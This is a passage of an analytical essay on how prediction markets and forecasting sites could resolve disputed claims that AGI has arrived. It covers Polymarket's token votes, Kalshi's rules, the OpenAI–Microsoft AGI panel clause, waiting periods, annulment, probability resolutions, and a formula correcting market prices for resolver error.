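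If no answer fits, administrators can label the question "ambiguous" or "annulled". A question is ambiguous when the facts are unclear, for example because news reports conflict, and annulled when the facts are clear but the question didn't provide for them. Nobody gets a score in either case. The question would therefore be ambiguous if nobody could establish whether Astra's test results were genuine, and would probably be annulled if the dispute were over whether those results amount to AGI.

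Kalshi decides the outcomes of its own markets. Its *Market Outcomes* gives the usual time for a decision as one hour to more than twelve, depending mostly on when the named source provides its data. Under its January 2025 rulebook, Kalshi can also refer a case to its Outcome Review Committee, which has 24 hours to reach a final decision.

Polymarket leaves disputes to the holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA. The documentation of Polymarket sets out these steps:

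1. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, typically $750.
2. Anyone who disagrees has two hours to dispute the answer by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the answer stands, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.
3. After a dispute, someone makes a second proposal, which others can dispute in the same way.
4. If someone disputes that too, both sides have 24 to 48 hours to post evidence in UMA's online chat.
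5. UMA holders vote, which takes about 48 hours.

A disputed market takes four to six days to settle, but traders dispute only about 1.5 percent of proposals, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). ClearMarket notes that only approved accounts can make proposals on the OpenAI question. This should keep out some frivolous proposals. But if one of those accounts had proposed "yes" on the afternoon of Astra's launch, sceptics would have had only two hours to object.

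The creator of the main LK-99 market on Manifold planned to take much longer. Superconductivity was not their field, so they promised to consult experts and to wait weeks or months after any positive preprint so that others could look for fraud. If the experts were split, the creator might resolve the market to a probability. If the experts didn't reply, the creator might resolve it based on Wikipedia as of 1 January 2025.

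A question's author can also deal with cases that nobody foresaw. In August 2023, traders asked how a question about LK-99 would resolve if the material contained tiny superconducting regions inside an insulator, so that the sample as a whole still had resistance. The author kept the original criteria but promised to consult specialists if the material clearly expelled magnetic fields, because it would be "perverse" to resolve "no" against the majority of experts. This flexibility is useful but depends on one person's honesty and willingness to do the work.

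### How a token vote went wrong

In March 2025 Polymarket had a $7 million market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. The price of "yes" rose from 9 to 100 percent between 24 and 25 March. Holders of the UMA token had voted "yes", although the two governments had not reached an official agreement (Malwa, 2025, *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves*).

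A 2026 edition of Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains how this happened. The governments had seemed to reach an agreement in February, but UMA's voters decided it didn't count as a full agreement, and the agreement then collapsed. In March a group of "yes" holders argued that it had qualified after all, choosing a time when Polymarket's staff were out of the office and few people were voting.

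Two minutes before the vote closed, a Polymarket employee recommended "no". Voters almost always follow the company's recommendation, but they no longer had time to switch. To preserve that record, Polymarket's representatives changed their recommendation to "yes", and the final vote was 99 percent in favour.

Many traders suspected instead that one large UMA holder had swung the result. Both explanations could be true. Voters in the minority lose some of their tokens to the majority, so each voter tries to guess how the others will vote. The true answer is usually the obvious guess, but even an honest voter who sees large holders backing the wrong answer has a financial reason to join them. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of these markets, five UMA wallets controlled 45.6 percent of the votes, and 13 controlled more than 65 percent, enough to decide the outcome.

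Polymarket admitted that the market had resolved too soon but refused to give refunds, on the grounds that this was not a "market failure".

Such breakdowns seem to be rare. Astral Codex Ten knew of no other case in which the voting system had really failed, when Polymarket was resolving about a thousand markets a month. Honest disagreements over wording are more common and more relevant to AGI. One market asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Traders had all seen the photographs but disagreed about whether this was a suit. UMA holders eventually voted "no" on the market, which had drawn more than $200 million in trading (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026, *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*).

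Later that year traders bet more than $59 million on whether Polymarket's own US platform would go live by the end of December. The company opened it to a small group of testers in November, and Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes how the dispute over the word "live" went to a token vote. The meaning of the word was still in dispute even though Polymarket presumably knew exactly what it had opened.

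A token vote is a poor way to settle a dispute about AGI because voters have no obvious answer to converge on. They would probably follow Polymarket's recommendation or the largest holders. An attacker would have little to win in the OpenAI market, though, because traders had put little money into it by June 2026.

AI models could help settle disputes like these. Wen and colleagues asked five models to resolve 259 disputed Polymarket markets using only information from before the vote. The best, DeepSeek V3.1, agreed with UMA's final answer 89.6 percent of the time, and the worst 71.4 percent. These figures measure agreement with the voters, not accuracy, so a model that resolved the mineral deal correctly would have been marked wrong. Some models may also have seen the outcomes in training.

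The models were much worse at predicting disputes from a question's rules. In a test where half the questions had led to disputes, the best model classified only 57 percent of them correctly. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes arise mainly from unexpected events and conflicting reports, not from poor wording, but the models may have been bad at spotting poor wording. Either way, a site can't count on knowing in advance which questions will need a panel.

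### The panel that was to verify AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft once had a procedure for deciding whether AGI had arrived. In 2019 OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, so someone might eventually have to say where "pre-AGI" ended. Willison (2026) follows the arrangement from then on in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter relies on the phrase "most economically valuable work", which is too vague for a contract worth billions. In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft used a financial test, under which AGI would exist once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profits are easier to check than generality, but "able to generate" still leaves room for argument, and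 a company could earn $100 billion from software that nobody would call general.

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft added a requirement that "an independent expert panel" verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). A positive verdict would have ended OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft. Until AGI, Microsoft also had exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and its Azure cloud service had exclusive rights to provide software access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI.

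The companies didn't announce who would sit on the panel, how it would vote or how long it would have. They had a contractual definition of AGI, since they referred to one the following February, but didn't publish it with the announcement. Only OpenAI could start the process. It had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and the panel protected Microsoft against that. But the announcement gave nobody a way to ask the panel about a model that OpenAI had chosen not to call AGI.

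OpenAI also put off defining another goal, a fully autonomous AI researcher. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped to have one by March 2028 and planned to "define what that means" at that point, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless then make it the linchpin*. A definition chosen after the system exists is of little use to people who have already bet on when it will arrive.

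In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that the two companies had amended their agreement. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft would keep its licence through 2032 but lose its exclusivity.

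The April announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause had ended, "as far as I can tell", while heise online's *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen their billion-dollar partnership* reported the clause's removal as fact. The clause is very probably gone, since the new terms leave the panel with nothing to decide. The arrangement had lasted six months, and OpenAI had not declared AGI in that time.

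The companies solved their problem by replacing a judgement about AGI with dates and a cap on payments. Other contract writers can often do the same because they ultimately care about money or time, but forecasters can't, because they want to know when AGI will arrive.

### Ruling at once or waiting

A resolver who waits can see how the first tests turn out. The table shows how many of the 15 settled announcements discussed earlier would have been settled after waits of different lengths.

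| Wait after the announcement | Settled by then |
|---|---|
| One month | 6 of 15 |
| Six months | 8 of 15 |
| One year | 10 of 15 |
| Two years | 13 of 15 |

Seven of the announcements were still unsettled after six months, and only the Wright brothers' turned out to be true. These are famous cases, so six in seven isn't a reliable estimate of how often such announcements are false. But a resolver who has to rule on a factual dispute after six months should probably lean towards "no".

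Ruling at once is especially risky when the answer depends on a single source. Polymarket ran a market on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, to be settled using maps from the Institute for the Study of War. A few hours before the market resolved, the institute's map showed a Russian advance that hadn't happened. The market resolved "yes", the advance disappeared from the map, and the institute called the edit that had added it "unapproved". Waiting a day or two would probably have prevented the error.

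Sources also correct honest mistakes. OpenAI changed Astra's published hallucination rate on launch day and later changed it back, so a question about that figure could have had different answers depending on when someone checked it. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* describes similar disputes over motor races, where people proposed answers based on early results that officials could still revise.

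However, long waits can distort prices. "Yes" can stay at about 5 percent after almost everyone has stopped believing in it, as with LK-99 on Manifold, because betting against it ties up funds for many months for a small gain.

A delayed verdict need not change the recorded date of arrival. For questions about when something will happen, Metaculus uses the date on which the criteria were met, even if it awards the points much later. *Whether Is Not When* (2026), a study of Polymarket prices, likewise dates each event by the first web report that satisfies the market's rule, because the time of resolution depends partly on how long the dispute process takes.

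Delaying a resolution helps only while there is still something to find out, and no test can settle what "AGI" means. A resolver should therefore wait for particular results, with a deadline, rather than wait for everyone to agree.

### Reversing or annulling an answer

Metaculus can change a resolution if it turns out to have been wrong given the information available at the time, while Kalshi treats its committee's decisions as final. A Kalshi market on how many people watched the 2025 Oscars was due to resolve when a major news source published the figures. The New York Times published preliminary figures within minutes of the ceremony, without labeling them as such, and reported higher ones the next day. Kalshi stuck with the first article, so traders who had predicted the correct number lost.

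Final decisions let winners spend their money, and a site can't easily recover payments it has already made. A site that only keeps scores can correct them without this problem, but it should still reverse a decision about AGI only for a mistake of fact, such as a faked test result. If most people in 2030 think that Astra was AGI, someone will ask for the "no" answers of 2026 to become "yes". Doing so would punish forecasters for failing to predict how the meaning of "AGI" would shift.

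Annulling a flawed question avoids declaring a winner, but the possibility of annulment also affects what people should forecast. Since annulled questions aren't scored, forecasters get the best expected score by considering only the cases in which the question is answered. Suppose a question has a 10 percent chance of resolving "yes", a 30 percent chance of resolving "no" and a 60 percent chance of annulment. The best forecast is 0.10 ÷ 0.40, or 25 percent. If the only realistic outcomes are "yes" and annulment, everyone should forecast close to 100 percent. Metaculus warns question writers about this.

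Some questions fail because they don't allow for a tie. Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi shared the World Blitz Chess title in 2024, but Polymarket's market allowed only one winner. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) mentions this problem. A market on which company will build AGI first could easily have the same problem, since models from three companies came close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 within about ten weeks.

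### Resolving to a probability

A resolver can also give a partial answer. If four of ten experts say "yes", the question might resolve to 0.4. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who said q on a question that resolves to r then receives:

score = r × ln(q) + (1 − r) × ln(1 − q)

The slope of this score with respect to q is r/q − (1 − r)/(1 − q). It is positive when q is below r and negative when q is above r, so the best forecast is r. If r is 0.4, a forecast of 40 percent scores −0.67, while 10 percent scores −0.98 and 90 percent scores −1.42.

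Forecasters seldom know r in advance, but the score is linear in r, so they should forecast its expected value. Someone who sees a 50 percent chance that r will be 0, a 30 percent chance that it will be 0.4 and a 20 percent chance that it will be 1 should forecast 32 percent (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1). On a market where each share pays r dollars, the fair price would be 32 cents.

The main advantage of a partial answer, such as 0.4 when 40 percent of a panel says "yes", is that it gives credit to people who foresaw the disagreement. But readers who see the result later may mistake 0.4 for the probability that AGI has arrived.

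If nobody can determine a contract's outcome, Kalshi's rulebook allows the company to split the payout according to the last traded price. A contract that last traded at 10 cents would then pay 10 cents to holders of "yes" and 90 cents to holders of "no". DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* reports that in early 2026 the company settled a $21.7 million Iran-related market this way after a person died, using the last price before the death.

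Settling an AGI market at the last price would be circular, because traders who expected this would be betting on one another's opinions. In a small market, one trader could also push the price up shortly before trading stopped. Kalshi's committee can set a fairer value if it thinks the last price is misleading, but it would then have to judge the outcome itself.

### Correcting a price for mistakes by the resolver

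A market price is at best the probability that a question will resolve "yes", which differs from the probability of the event if the resolver can make mistakes. Let π be the probability of the event. Let α be the chance that the question resolves "yes" if the event has not happened, and β the chance that it resolves "no" if the event has happened. The price p should then be:

p = π × (1 − β) + (1 − π) × α

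Solving for π gives:

π = (p − α) ÷ (1 − α − β)

Suppose an AGI question trades at 13 percent, and the resolver has a 10 percent chance of wrongly answering "yes" if AGI has not arrived and a 5 percent chance of wrongly answering "no" if it has. The implied probability of AGI is (0.13 − 0.10) ÷ (1 − 0.10 − 0.05), or about 3.5 percent. Nearly three-quarters of the price comes from the chance of a wrong "yes".

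The result depends heavily on α when the price is low. This table keeps the price at 13 percent and β at 5 percent.

| Chance of a wrong "yes" (α) | Implied probability of the event |
|---|---|
| 0% | 13.7% |
| 5% | 8.9% |
| 10% | 3.5% |
| 12% | 1.2% |

Raising β matters much less here. With α at 10 percent, raising β from 5 to 30 percent would increase the implied probability only from 3.5 to 5 percent. If α is greater than the price, the formula gives a negative number, so either the traders think a wrong "yes" is less likely than the person using the formula does, or the price is wrong.

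For ordinary markets, α is probably very small, since traders dispute few proposals. A forecaster shouldn't use that low rate for AGI, because people are likely to dispute an AGI claim. Disputes such as the one over Zelensky's suit are a better guide, though there are too few of them to give a precise figure.

The formula also works when the question measures something different from what the reader cares about. The two imaginary forecasters from earlier both gave a 12.5 percent chance that OpenAI would announce AGI, and both assumed a 5 percent chance of an announcement if OpenAI had not built it. One thought OpenAI would stay silent about real AGI 70 percent of the time, and the other 20 percent. Using those figures for β recovers the probabilities they originally gave to OpenAI building AGI, which were 30 percent and 10 percent.

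Forecasters should apply the correction in reverse, because their score will depend on what the resolver decides. Someone who thinks AGI has a 3.5 percent chance of arriving, and accepts the error rates in the first example, should forecast 13 percent.

### Steps for a resolver facing an AGI claim

A resolver could reasonably handle an AGI claim in this order.

1. Write down what the criteria require before reading the arguments about the claim. If the question is about a statement by OpenAI, the model's abilities are irrelevant. Traders may object that they were betting on AGI, not on the wording of a press release, and that a literal ruling defeats the purpose of the question. But other traders set their prices by the text, and it would be unfair to make them lose for having read it. The purpose of the question should matter only where the text leaves a gap.

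2. Announce that the question is under review, and publish any clarification well before anyone votes. A clarification can change the value of bets people have already made, which is a good reason to keep it narrow. Saying nothing doesn't protect those people, though, since the ruling will have to interpret the unclear words anyway. In the mineral-deal vote, guidance that came two minutes before the end was useless.

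3. List the facts on which the answer depends, and give outsiders a deadline for testing them. Six months should be enough for a model that the public can use. If the deadline passes without adequate tests, the answer is "no". This could produce a wrong "no" if the company restricts access to a system that really qualifies. The company can prevent that by letting testers in, whereas outsiders can do nothing about a false claim that they are unable to examine.

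4. Put any remaining disagreement to a panel that the site appointed before the claim, with no members who have bet on the question or work for an AI company. Each member should vote privately before hearing from the others. Sceptics will say that whoever chooses the panel chooses the answer, and they would be right if the panel had to decide whether a system "is AGI". The choice matters less if the members judge specific tasks, such as a month of an accountant's work.

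5. Resolve "yes" or "no" if at least two-thirds of the panel agree. If the panel is more evenly split and the rules allow it, resolve to the share that voted "yes", and annul only if the criteria don't fit what happened. A partial answer can look like a way of avoiding a decision, and forecasters who wanted a clear verdict will be disappointed. But after a five-to-four vote, replacing a single member could turn a full "yes" into a full "no", while a partial answer would move only from 0.56 to 0.44.

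6. Allow corrections for a year, but only for mistakes of fact. This is hard to do on a site that pays out money, because the winners may have spent it. Such a site should hold the money until the testing deadline and treat its ruling as final, while a site that keeps scores can simply recalculate them. A year won't catch everything, since investigators took 23 months to expose the faked stem-cell results from Seoul. A longer period would catch more errors, but forecasters would also have to wait longer for a final score.
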